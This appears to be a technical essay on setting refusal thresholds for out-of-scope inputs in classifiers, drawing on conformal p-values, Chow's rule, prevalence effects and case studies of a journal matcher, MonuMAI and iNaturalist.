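A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.45, and a cosine of 0.5 to a distance of 1. For lists of word weights, a cosine of 0 roughly means that two texts are unrelated, and 1 that they are identical, because texts with no words in common have a cosine of 0. This scale often fails for embeddings from neural networks, because the embeddings of unrelated texts can have a large part in common. A tool that refuses only manuscripts whose nearest articles have cosines below 0.5 could therefore accept manuscripts unrelated to its corpus.

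A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose an embedding is the average of the vectors for a text's words. Each word's vector has a part that all words share, of length 1, and an individual part of length 3 that points in its own direction. When the model averages nine unrelated words, their individual parts largely cancel, leaving a length of about 3/√9, or 1. Two unrelated nine-word texts then have a cosine of about

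1² / (1² + 1²) = 0.5

With 225 words, the individual part shrinks to 3/√225, or 0.2, and the cosine of two unrelated texts rises to 1/(1 + 0.04), or 0.96. These texts are no more related in subject than the shorter pair, but they look almost identical because averaging has removed most of what distinguished them.

Modern embedding models do much more than average the words in a text, so these numbers don't apply to them directly. But the level of their cosines can still vary with the length of the text, the model and the field. For example, two biomedical abstracts on unrelated diseases share a format, vocabulary and way of reporting results, so their cosine may be higher than that of two unrelated newspaper articles.

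Training often doesn't set the overall level of cosine similarity scores. The original SPECTER model, for example, learned only which of two papers should be closer to a third, so cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 would meet that goal as well as 0.3 and 0.2. Subtracting the corpus's average embedding from each text's embedding removes much of what the embeddings have in common, but the resulting scores depend on which texts were averaged.

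### Adding a score to a journal matcher

A more reliable approach is to compare a manuscript's distance with those of articles that the corpus is known to cover. A developer could do this in five steps:

1. Set aside 999 recent articles from across the corpus and remove them from the search index. Otherwise, each would find itself at a distance of zero.
2. Convert the title and abstract of every article into an embedding of length one, using the same model throughout.
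3. For each of the 999 held-out articles, record the raw distance to its tenth-nearest article in the index.
4. Measure the same distance for a new manuscript, and count how many held-out articles are at least as far from their own tenth neighbour. Add one to the count and divide by 1,000.
5. Refuse, or show a warning, if the resulting share is below a chosen level, such as 5%.

The share in step 4 is the same kind of p-value that conformal prediction uses, but it covers the whole corpus instead of a single journal. If new in-scope manuscripts resemble the held-out articles, a tool set to a 5% level will refuse about 5% of them.

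The held-out articles should also look like what users submit. If users paste rough 80-word summaries and the held-out articles have polished 250-word abstracts, the difference in length and style may change the distances. Papers on subjects with few articles in the corpus will usually have larger distances, so a developer might compare them with held-out articles on similarly rare subjects.

This procedure checks whether a manuscript fits the corpus, but not whether it fits the catalogue. The dental radiology paper would pass easily, although none of the publisher's forty journals would take it. The developer can also measure the manuscript's distance to articles from those forty journals alone, and compare it with the distances for held-out articles from the same journals. If a manuscript is close to the corpus but far from the forty journals, the tool can report that its corpus covers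 the subject but that it has no journal to suggest. If the manuscript is far from both, its subject is probably outside the corpus.

Some invented results show what the corpus check could and couldn't do for a biomedical matcher:

| Manuscript | Distance to tenth article | Held-out articles at least as far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney-transplant trial | 0.48 | 612 | 61.3% |
| Hospital negligence | 0.66 | 141 | 14.2% |
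| Malaria trial, badly translated | 0.71 | 64 | 6.5% |
| Manorial courts | 0.93 | 1 | 0.2% |

At a level of 5%, the tool refuses the historian's article and accepts the other three, including the one on negligence. Raising the level to 15% would make it refuse the negligence article, but also the malaria trial and about 15% of all in-scope manuscripts. The tool can't refuse the negligence article and accept the malaria trial at any level, because the negligence article scores as the better fit. To correct that, the developer would need a different embedding model or a classifier trained with legal articles among its outliers.

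## Where should the threshold lie, and what does it cost?

The threshold determines which mistakes a tool makes. In the last example, raising the level from 5% to 15% made the tool reject the article on hospital negligence but roughly tripled the false refusals. A setting can avoid both kinds of error only if the scores of in-scope and out-of-scope inputs don't overlap, and with near inputs they usually overlap.

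The harm an error does depends on what the author does next. An author who trusts a bad suggestion can lose around six weeks waiting for a rejection, while one who receives a false refusal loses the time it takes to find a journal some other way. An obviously wrong suggestion, like the genetics journal suggested to the historian, does almost no harm. False acceptances do the most harm when the suggestion is plausible, and these are also the hardest to catch.

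### What AUROC and FPR95 leave out

Research on out-of-scope detection mostly reports two measures, according to *STOOD-X methodology* (2025). One is the AUROC, the area under a curve. To draw the curve, researchers move the threshold across the whole range of scores and plot the share of out-of-scope inputs that the tool catches against the share of in-scope inputs that it wrongly refuses. The area equals the chance that the tool rates a random out-of-scope input as more likely to be out of scope than a random in-scope input. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted when they adopted the AUROC that it avoids the choice of a threshold.

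The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%) describes one point on the curve. It is usually the share of out-of-scope inputs that a tool accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-scope ones. But Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers swap the two groups. In those papers, an FPR95 of 20% means that a tool rejects 20% of in-scope inputs when its threshold rejects 95% of out-of-scope ones.

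Two hypothetical tools show how little either number helps in judging a particular setting. Tool A rates 90% of out-of-scope manuscripts as stranger than any in-scope manuscript, and the other 10% as more familiar than any in-scope manuscript. Tool B rates 10% of in-scope manuscripts as stranger than any out-of-scope manuscript, and the other 90% as more familiar than any out-of-scope manuscript.

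| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
| FPR95 | 10% | 100% |
| Out-of-scope inputs caught at 5% false refusals | 90% | 0% |
| Out-of-scope inputs caught at 10% false refusals | 90% | 100% |

The AUROC doesn't distinguish between the tools. A has a much better FPR95, but B is the better choice for an owner who can tolerate 10% false refusals. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which compares detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, also found that the measures diverge in some settings. It advises developers to decide which property matters most before they pick a detector.

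A deployed tool also has to use one threshold for every input. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried two such thresholds on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using a score based on the highest class probability. One threshold rejected 5% of familiar images, and the stricter one rejected 19.6%.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Missed at 5% false refusals | Missed at 19.6% false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
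| Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects) | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 17.0% |

At the first threshold, the tool missed half the house numbers, despite an AUROC of 89.9%. A second method was more consistent, missing between 5% and 14% at the same rate of false refusals. An owner who doesn't know what users will submit can't tell which row of such a table applies.

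### A percentile of held-out scores

The simplest way to set a threshold is to choose a tolerable rate of false refusals and read the threshold off a set of in-scope scores. *DSDE* (2024) gives the usual formula, for a score that is higher when an input is more familiar:

threshold = smallest s for which at least a share α of in-scope scores are ≤ s

With 1,000 articles and α at 5%, the threshold is the 50th lowest score, and the tool refuses anything at or below it. The articles should not come from the tool's training data. Training articles usually get higher scores than new ones, so with a threshold based on them, the tool would refuse more than 5% of new manuscripts.

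This method needs no out-of-scope examples, but it doesn't estimate how many out-of-scope inputs the tool will catch. Developers often tune their detectors on another dataset that stands in for unknown inputs. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, object that such a dataset may be hard to get and may not represent the inputs the tool actually receives.

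*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) uses a different stand-in for out-of-scope inputs, held-out inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For a journal matcher, these would be articles whose actual journal was not ranked first. In the paper's image tests, the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones was always stricter than the best threshold for out-of-scope images, so the method erred towards refusal. That may not hold for journal matching, where many wrong answers would be near-ties between two suitable journals.

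### What a conformal p-value guarantees

The p-value in the last section's five-step procedure is a percentile with a small correction. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, work out what it guarantees. The held-out articles form a *calibration set* of size *n*, and

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs at least as unusual as the new one) / (n + 1)

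Suppose a tool has 199 calibration articles and refuses a new manuscript when p is 5% or less. If nine of the articles are at least as unusual as the manuscript, p is 10/200, or exactly 5%, and the tool refuses. If ten are, p is 5.5% and it answers.

The guarantee is that, on average, the tool refuses no more than 5% of in-scope manuscripts. It holds for any score, as long as new in-scope manuscripts resemble the calibration set. It doesn't cover out-of-scope inputs, so a tool that scored manuscripts at random would satisfy it but catch only 5% of the out-of-scope ones.

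The limit on false refusals holds on average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one. Bates and colleagues show that the actual rate of false refusals for one calibration set follows a *Beta distribution*, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For 199 articles and a 5% limit, it is Beta(10, 190). Its average is 5%, but about one calibration set in ten gives a rate below 3% or above 8%. With 1,999 articles, nine sets in ten give a rate between about 4.2% and 5.8%.

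Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this on real data in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. They drew 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each, and the rates varied roughly as the theory predicts. They warn that published AUROC and FPR95 figures also come from finite samples and so can look better than the true values.

A developer who wants more assurance can choose a stricter cut-off that keeps the rate of false refusals under the limit with a chosen probability. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) does this for images. A tool with 199 calibration articles, for example, should refuse a manuscript only when five or fewer of those articles are as unusual as the manuscript, which means a p-value of 3% or less. The Beta distribution then gives about a 94% chance that the tool's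 true rate of false refusals is below 5%. With the stricter cut-off, the tool will catch fewer out-of-scope manuscripts.

### One threshold or one per field

A tool can wrongly refuse only 5% of in-scope manuscripts overall and still wrongly refuse nearly a third of those from some fields. Suppose 90% of in-scope manuscripts come from large fields, where the tool wrongly refuses 2%, and 10% come from small fields, where it wrongly refuses 32%. The overall rate is then 5%.

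*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes such a case with microscope images of tissue, where a single threshold that accepted 99% of all known samples rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant fraction of the known abnormalities. The paper instead sets a separate threshold for each class from that class's scores, and applies the one for the class the classifier predicts. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) applies the same idea to any detector whose score depends on the predicted class.

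For a journal matcher, the classes would be fields, and small fields would have too few calibration articles. With three articles on a tropical infection, the lowest possible p-value is 1/4, so at a 5% limit the tool could never refuse a manuscript placed in that field. It needs at least 19 articles in a field before it can refuse any manuscript there, and far more for a steady refusal rate. A developer could pool several rare subjects that have similar scores.

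The tool also has to assign a manuscript to a field before it can test whether the manuscript belongs to any. It might place the negligence article in health policy, where the threshold is loose because papers differ widely. Separate thresholds for each field even out false refusals across fields, but they can admit more out-of-scope manuscripts to the most varied fields.

### Chow's rule and the answer that isn't there

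None of these methods takes account of what errors cost. Chow's rule does. It sets the cost of a wrong answer at 1 and the cost of a refusal at *c*. If the best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average and refusing costs *c*, so the tool should refuse when

highest class probability < 1 − c

Suppose a wrong submission delays an author by 40 days and a refusal leads to four days of searching. Then *c* is 0.1, and the tool should answer only if its match is at least 90% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If *c* is 0.2, for instance, the tool should answer whether the probability is 88% or 96%, since both are above 80%.

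Some wrong answers are worse than others. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states a more general version of the rule that allows for this, refusing when the expected loss from answering is at least *c*. Take the paper on diabetes in pregnancy, with a 50% probability for an obstetrics journal, 45% for an endocrinology journal and 5% for others. With *c* at 0.1, the simple rule refuses it. But suppose the loss is only 0.1 for sending it to obstetrics when endocrinology was the better choice, and 1 if another journal was. The expected loss is then 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.095, which is below *c*, so the tool answers.

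Chow's rule works well when the doubt is between known answers, but it assumes that one of them is right. Suppose the negligence article has a 90% chance of belonging in a law journal, 9.5% in a public health journal and 0.5% in a surgery journal. A tool with no law journals in its catalogue rescales the other two probabilities to total 100%, which gives public health 95%. Under Chow's rule, the tool then suggests the public health journal, although that suggestion has a 9.5% chance of being right.

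Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that no fixed threshold on the highest probability can repair this in general. If a manuscript suits all the known journals equally, for example, its highest probability is the same whether the chance of an unknown subject is 1% or 99%. The best possible rule has a second term. It refuses when

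(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − highest probability) + c_out × ratio > c_in

Here c_in is the cost of refusing an in-scope input, c_out is the cost of answering an out-of-scope one, and the rest of 1 is the cost of a wrong answer to an in-scope input. The ratio is how common such a manuscript is among out-of-scope inputs, divided by how common it is among in-scope ones. With c_in at 0.1 and c_out at 0.4, three manuscripts might come out like this:

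| Manuscript | Highest probability | Ratio | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney-transplant trial | 95% | 0.01 | 0.029 | Answer |
| Diabetes in pregnancy | 50% | 0.01 | 0.254 | Refuse (tie) |
| Hospital negligence | 95% | 2 | 0.825 | Refuse (out of scope) |

The two terms also show why the tool is refusing, so it could still offer the diabetes researcher a shortlist. In practice nobody knows the ratio, because it depends on inputs the developer hasn't seen. When Narasimhan and colleagues have no out-of-scope examples, they use an existing scope score instead. The two costs also depend on what share of inputs is out of scope, which the owner has to estimate.

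### Thresholds from users' feedback

One check from work on recommenders that suits a ranked list of journals is whether a higher threshold helps. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, shows that raising the threshold improves the remaining answers at every step only if no band of confidence scores is more accurate than everything above it. Suppose a tool's suggestions are right 75% of the time at confidences between 0.7 and 0.9, but only 70% of the time above 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would then discard the better suggestions. The tool's owner can look for such reversals in held-out data.

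In Doku's tests, refusing worked well when the system was unsure because it had little data, as with a new user, but badly when tastes had changed over time. On film ratings split by date, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings produced as many reversals as refusing at random. A journal matcher might have the same trouble with a journal that has published thousands of papers but recently changed its scope.

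The second check sets the threshold from complaints. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, use *conformal risk control*, which limits the average share of recommended items that users flag as unwanted. The system shows only items whose relevance score is at least λ, and picks the lowest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × average flagged share + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The average is taken over *n* past users. If *n* is 199 and the limit is 10%, at most about 9.5% of those users can be flagged. A publisher with feedback like Manuscript Matcher's could set a minimum score for its journals this way.

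A stricter λ leaves fewer items, and for some manuscripts it may leave none. De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos that the user has already watched without complaint, but a journal finder has no such reserve, so it would have to refuse the manuscript. Users cannot flag anything in an empty list, so a tool could meet any limit by refusing everybody, and the owner would have to track refusals separately. The limit also covers only what users report, and many people probably skip what they dislike without flagging it. In the data from a Chinese video platform, over 95% of the users studied had flagged at most one video in a hundred.

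A high average score can also hide serious mistakes. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) scores each film recommendation as the user's rating out of five minus three, with zero for recommending nothing. A rule that maximised the expected score had the best average, but it often recommended films that users rated 1 or 2. A film with a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 1 has an expected score of 0.4, so the rule would recommend it over nothing.

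### How many refusals are right?

Even a good detector's refusals can be mostly wrong if out-of-scope inputs are rare. Suppose a tool catches 90% of out-of-scope manuscripts and wrongly refuses 5% of in-scope ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 manuscripts when 20 are out of scope and when 200 are.

| | 20 out of scope | 200 out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 18 | 180 |
| False refusals | 49 | 40 |
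| All refusals | 67 | 220 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 27% | 82% |
| Out-of-scope manuscripts among those accepted | 2 of 933 | 20 of 780 |

The tool and its threshold are the same in both columns. Only the *prevalence*, the share of inputs that are out of scope, has changed. With prevalence written as π,

share of refusals that are right = π × catch rate / (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-refusal rate)

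Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect with a program that uses sudden moves in share-index prices to detect official economic announcements. They ran it on three lists of dates, in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the dates had a real announcement. Respectively, 100%, 91% and 18% of the program's detections were correct. Anyone who had tested the program on the first two lists would have expected about 95% of its detections on the third to be correct, whereas the formula predicted 17.7%.

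Prevalence can also change which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examines software that spots AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alerts would be right, compared with 13% for a combination of several detectors that raises 9.4 times as many false alarms. The study recommends that users set thresholds based on the prevalence in their own images.

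A tool may be worth having even if only 27% of its refusals are correct. Under the delays assumed for Chow's rule, authors lose 196 days to searching after the 49 false refusals. If all 18 authors with out-of-scope manuscripts would have followed a bad suggestion, the correct refusals save them 720 days. If only one in ten would have, the correct refusals save 72 days, and the tool wastes more time than it saves. Either way, an author who gets a refusal should know that it is probably wrong.

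An owner who can process manuscripts in batches can limit the share of refusals that are wrong. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values work with the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. It sorts the *m* p-values in a batch from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most k × α/m, and refuses those *k* manuscripts. On average, at most a share α of the refusals are wrong. The procedure needs a large calibration set. With 199 calibration articles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5%. For 1,000 manuscripts and an α of 20%, the limit k × α/m reaches 0.5% only once k is 25, so the tool must refuse at least 25 manuscripts or none at all.

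### Estimating prevalence from logs

The refusal rate in a tool's logs is a poor estimate of prevalence. In the first column of the table, the tool refuses 6.7% of manuscripts although only 2% are out of scope. An owner who knows both error rates can correct for this:

prevalence = (refusal rate − false-refusal rate) / (catch rate − false-refusal rate)

This gives a prevalence of (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. But when prevalence is low, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-refusal rate. If the true rate were 6%, the estimate from the same log would be 0.8%, and with a calibration set of 199 articles, the rate can easily be off by one percentage point.

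Bates and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the out-of-scope share without a catch rate, developed by the statistician John Storey. In-scope p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half should exceed 0.5, while clearly out-of-scope inputs should have low p-values. If 4,900 of 10,000 logged p-values exceed 0.5, roughly 9,800 manuscripts are in scope and 2% are not. The owner needs to store only the p-values, which helps when the manuscripts are confidential. But out-of-scope inputs that resemble in-scope ones can have high p-values, and the method counts those as in scope. The calibration set also matters even more here, because with 1,999 articles, random variation in the set typically shifts the estimate by about two percentage points, as much as the out-of-scope share itself.

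Having someone read a random sample of the logged inputs is more reliable, provided the sample includes accepted inputs, since the missed cases are among them. If 10 of 500 manuscripts turn out to be out of scope, the prevalence is probably between 1% and 3.6%. The owner can then use the sample to interpret later logs, and *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) examines this approach for classifiers in general. The interpretation depends on what has stayed the same since someone read the sample.

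Suppose the sample showed that 27% of refused manuscripts and 0.2% of accepted ones were out of scope, and prevalence then rises from 2% to 20%. If the owner applied these old percentages to the second column of the table, they would estimate 61 out-of-scope manuscripts instead of 200. If they assumed instead that the catch rate and the false-refusal rate had not changed, they would get 200, but only if the new out-of-scope manuscripts are as easy to catch as the old ones.

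## What happens when a deployed recognition app is able to refuse?

Recognition apps will get out-of-scope inputs because people can point a phone at anything. Two of these apps provide evidence about refusals that the journal matchers do not. MonuMAI names the architectural style of a monument in a photograph, and its developers have used more than 6,000 images, most of them out of scope, to test two ways of refusing. iNaturalist, an app and website for identifying wildlife, often gives a broader answer, such as a genus instead of a species, rather than refusing outright.

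### MonuMAI's accidental filter

MonuMAI covers four styles: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the app runs two models on each photograph. One picks a style, and the other searches for 15 architectural elements, such as horseshoe arches and twisted columns, and marks them on the picture.

The style model assigns one of its four styles to every photograph, even one of a dog. The app refuses a photograph only if its other model finds no architectural elements, such as arches, columns or doorways. That model works as a partial filter because a photograph without any of these elements probably doesn't show a monument, although the developers didn't design it to check scope.

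The filter fails when something else resembles an arch or a column, as reflections and repetitive patterns can. Some users submit such images on purpose to fool the app. The filter also does little to exclude monuments in other styles. A Romanesque church has real arches and columns, so it would probably pass, and the app would then assign it to one of its four styles. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues report that monuments in unfamiliar styles often get confident labels, along with plausible but incorrect elements.

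### Four checks instead of one

The filter they propose as a replacement puts each photograph through four checks in turn:

1. **Photograph check.** Is this an ordinary colour photograph of the real world? A detector designed for far out-of-scope inputs rejects images such as handwritten digits and close-ups of textures.
2. **Building check.** Does it show a building? A classifier decides, after training on 50,000 images of buildings and 50,000 of other things.
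3. **Monument check.** Is the building a monument? Another classifier separates monuments from ordinary buildings.
4. **Style check.** Is the monument in one of the four styles? A retrained version of MonuMAI's own style model decides.

Checking first for a photograph, then for a building, and then for a monument makes the checks easier to build. Nobody can collect examples of everything that isn't a monument. After the photograph check removes the more unusual images, the building check only has to distinguish buildings from other things people photograph, and large public collections of such photographs exist. The monument check then deals mainly with buildings.

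To train the monument check, the developers collected images from Wikimedia Commons and removed unsuitable ones with CLIP, a model that produces comparable embeddings for images and text. They wrote several descriptions of each kind of image they wanted and kept an image if its cosine similarity to at least one description was 0.25 or higher. They had tuned this cut-off on manually checked images.

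The style check uses outlier exposure, with monuments from around the world as the outliers. It measures how evenly the model spreads its shares over the four styles:

entropy = −(sum of share × log(share) over the four styles)

| Shares of the four styles | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.69 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 |

The app refuses a monument if the entropy of its prediction is too high. Training pushes unfamiliar styles towards high entropy, but a façade that is half Gothic and half Renaissance might have moderate entropy. A strict threshold would then reject it as an unknown style, although the app covers both styles. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues include mixed-style façades among their examples of errors at this check. They still see a benefit in the model's uncertainty, because experts can look through the rejected monuments for styles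 to add.

### What the new filter gained and lost

The test images came mainly from MonuMAI's users, with others from Wikimedia. Of the 6,354 images, 1,038 showed monuments in the four styles. The rest were 1,550 images unlike ordinary photographs, 1,518 photographs without a building, 1,467 ordinary buildings and 781 monuments in other styles.

| | Original filter | Four checks |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of accepted images that were in scope) | 41% | 88% |
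| Recall (share of in-scope images accepted) | 90% | 76% |
| False refusals, as a share of in-scope images | 10% | 24% |
| False acceptances, as a share of out-of-scope images | 25% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the precision and recall reported in the paper. For example, the four checks accepted about 791 of the 1,038 in-scope images. If these made up 88.2% of everything accepted, the filter also accepted about 106 of the 5,316 out-of-scope images, or 2%.

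Most of the lost recall comes from the style check. The photograph check passed 97.8% of the images it should have passed, and the building check passed 98.0%. Of the monuments in known styles, the monument check passed 94.2% and the style check 81.2%. Multiplying the four rates gives 73%, close to the measured 76%. (The rates for the photograph and building checks cover a wider range of images, so the two figures needn't agree exactly.)

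The developers say they set the threshold for the style check at the 95th percentile of entropy for monuments in known styles. The check should therefore refuse about 5% of such monuments, but in the test it refused 19%. Users' photographs may well be less tidy than those used to set the threshold. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues attribute much of the lost recall to partial views, obstructions and unusual angles. Like the badly translated malaria abstract, these photographs were unusual in appearance but not in subject.

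### Would MonuMAI's users be better off?

The test can't settle this by itself, because 84% of its images were out of scope. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that such a mix favours the accuracy of a strict filter. They don't report what share of the app's uploads is out of scope, but it could be far lower. If it were 5%, the error rates from the test would give these results for 1,000 uploads:

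| | Original filter | Four checks |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals (of 950 in-scope photographs) | 96 | 226 |
| False acceptances (of 50 out-of-scope photographs) | 12 | 1 |
| All errors | 108 | 227 |

The new filter would prevent 11 false acceptances but cause 130 more false refusals. If both errors are equally bad, the filter is an improvement only when more than about 37% of uploads are out of scope. If 5% are out of scope, a false acceptance would have to be about 11 times as bad as a false refusal to justify the change.

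A false acceptance is harmless when someone uploads a picture of a dog and gets the answer "Gothic", but someone who photographs a Romanesque church and gets the same answer may believe it. The 2% rate could be too low for monuments in other styles, like that church. If all 106 false acceptances in the test were such monuments, the filter wrongly accepted 14% of them. The true figure is below that, but these monuments were probably overrepresented among the errors, as inputs similar to the training data were in tests of other detectors.

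The app's owners may also weigh the errors differently from its users. MonuMAI is a citizen-science project, and experts can review users' photographs and add them to its dataset. Each irrelevant photograph the app accepts could give these experts more work, while a false refusal leaves the tourist without an answer.

The developers could make the new filter less strict, most obviously by loosening the style check. They recommend adjusting each check's threshold to suit the application. Loosening the style check can't recover photographs that the other checks reject, so recall could rise to between 90% and 94%, judging by the rates above, which would match or slightly exceed the original filter's recall. The new filter also has the higher AUROC, at 96% against 93%, which suggests that it would accept fewer out-of-scope images than the original at a similar recall. But a looser style check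 would admit more monuments in other styles, which are the errors users are least likely to notice.

### How iNaturalist gives a broader answer

People post photographs of plants, animals and fungi on iNaturalist, and other users confirm or correct the identifications. A model suggests names for each photograph. Biologists group species into genera, genera into families, and so on up to all living things, so when the model can't identify the species, the app can still name a broader group, an option MonuMAI lacks.

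The crab genus *Carpilius*, for example, has three species. iNaturalist's *A new computer vision model including 4,717 new taxa* (2022) mentions that the previous model covered the spotted reef crab and the convex crab but not the batwing coral crab. A photograph of a batwing coral crab therefore had no correct species in the catalogue. Suppose the model gave it these shares:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
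| Spotted reef crab | 50% |
| Convex crab | 42% |
| All other crabs | 6% |
| Everything else | 2% |

A crab can belong to only one species, so the share for a group is the sum of the shares for its species. Here the genus *Carpilius* gets 92%, and crabs as a whole get 98%. An app that requires 90% before it makes a recommendation would not name a species, but it would correctly name the genus, even though the animal wasn't in its catalogue.

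In *AI training*, a forum thread, a member of iNaturalist's team described a demonstration in which confidence rose in the same way. Given a drawing of a woodpecker, a model assigned 75% confidence to pileated woodpecker, 92% to the woodpecker order and 99% to birds.

This fallback works only if the model divides its score among related species. If the model had given the spotted reef crab 95%, the app would have named the wrong species, and adding up shares would not have helped. An object that isn't alive causes a different problem. A garden gnome might get 30% for various mushrooms, 25% for parrots and the rest for assorted beetles and flowers. The total for all living things is still 100%, because the model has no category for anything else. In *Don't suggest genus for monotypic genera (computer vision)*, a forum thread, one user suggested going no higher than a class, such as birds or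 insects, because "We're pretty sure it's Life" helps nobody. With that limit, the app would have to refuse to identify the gnome.

### Species with too few photographs

The model also needs enough photographs of a species to learn it. iNaturalist's 2018 model left out species with fewer than a minimum number of photographs and scored only the rest. The developers then derived broader suggestions from those scores. According to iNaturalist's June 2019 post *Vision Model Updates*, for the next model they instead combined the photographs of rare species within a genus, or within a larger group if the genus still had too few, so the model could score that group directly.

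Before September 2022, for instance, each of the four bird species in the curassow genus *Mitu* had too few photographs, so the model included only the genus. It could still identify a photograph of any of them as *Mitu*. Under the 2018 approach, the model would have learned nothing from these birds, and photographs of them would have been out of scope.

The catalogue has since grown to 112,613 *taxa* (species or larger groups), according to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026). A taxon enters the model once it has around 100 photographs from 60 observations. iNaturalist (2026) reports that version 2.30 reached its new phone app in July, in a slightly simpler form than on the website.

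Even a species in the catalogue can be hard to identify if the photograph is unusual. According to iNaturalist's help page, the model learns to recognise typical iNaturalist photographs of a species, which mostly show living things outdoors. It probably won't do well with pinned insects from a museum drawer. A broader answer such as "beetle" might help there too, but only if the model still recognises the insect as one.

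### How often was the broader answer right?

The clearest figures are from 2017. In July of that year, soon after the suggestions arrived in the iPhone app, SummitMetroParks-NaturalResources (2017), in *Identification Tool Suggestions*, complained that "the craziest species" were turning up in its projects. Scott Loarie, a co-director of iNaturalist, replied with results from a test on 50,000 photographs chosen to represent everything on the site. The model ranked the correct species first for 57% of them. It found a common ancestor to recommend for 77%, and that recommendation was right 93% of the time. For the remaining 23%, the app showed a message that it wasn't confident enough to recommend anything.

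For 1,000 photographs, this works out as follows:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the top species | 570 | 430 | 0 |
| Recommend a common ancestor when confident | 716 | 54 | 230 |

Broader answers and refusals together reduced the errors from 430 to 54. The comparison makes the second policy look somewhat better than it is, because "beetle" is easier to get right than a particular species. But a user who knows nothing about beetles is better off with a correct group than with an incorrect species.

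After the refusal, the message offered the app's top ten suggestions, but the figures are little guide to how good these were. Over the whole test, the top ten included the correct species for 78% of photographs, or 780 in 1,000. Those 780 could include all 770 photographs with a recommendation and only ten of the 230 without one. They could also include all 230. The list shown after a refusal might therefore have contained the correct species anywhere from 4% to 100% of the time, which is too wide a range to help a user decide whether to look through it.

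In 2019, iNaturalist compared the old and new models on random observations from four regions and sorted the results into "right", "wrong" and "unable to determine". A suggestion counted as right if it named the correct taxon or any larger group containing it. In California, the two models got about the same number right, though the old one's suggestions were more specific. In South Africa, the new model got many more right and fewer wrong, and it named nearly twice as many species correctly.

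This is a better way to report results than a single accuracy figure because it shows the model's refusals. The "right" category can still mislead, since a model that answered "living thing" every time would be right about every organism, so iNaturalist also reported how specific the suggestions were. The "unable to determine" category combines blurry photographs that nobody could identify with clear ones that the model should have been able to identify.

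The developers made the same trade-off when they compressed the model to fit on phones. The compressed model was slightly less accurate, so they let it recommend larger groups to keep its error rate about the same as the website's. Users of Seek, iNaturalist's simpler app, therefore got answers that were less specific but, on average, wrong about as often.

More recent accuracy figures can't be compared with these. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* reports an average accuracy of 90.7% in 2024, when the model could also use location. But the test used only "Research Grade" observations, a status that requires users to agree on an identification. Photographs that nobody could identify tend not to reach that grade, though they are among the most likely to need a refusal.

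### What users do with the suggestions

If an app refuses and then lists ten species, many people will pick one. Sexton (2018), in *Overuse of AI suggestions*, complained that inexperienced users were "just blindly selecting the first suggested ID" and filling the database with mistakes. A year earlier, Loarie had explained that the developers put the broader recommendation at the top of the list to discourage people from going straight to the first species. When the app had no such recommendation, the first species was the most prominent choice.

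*In cases where the CV is not "pretty sure" of anything*, a request on iNaturalist's forum, describes a case in which the app had no confident identification, yet its first two suggestions were both species and both wrong. The request was for the app always to show the group that its top suggestions have in common, even if that was only "fly". Even a label that broad would be useful on iNaturalist because specialists search for unidentified photographs in their own group, so someone who knows flies could find a photograph labelled "fly" but might never see one labelled "unknown".

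A journal matcher could also give a broader answer, such as "obstetrics or endocrinology" for the paper on diabetes in pregnancy. But an author can't submit to a field, and no specialist will narrow the answer down to a journal. The answer would help only if it came with something the author could act on, such as a list of journals in those fields.

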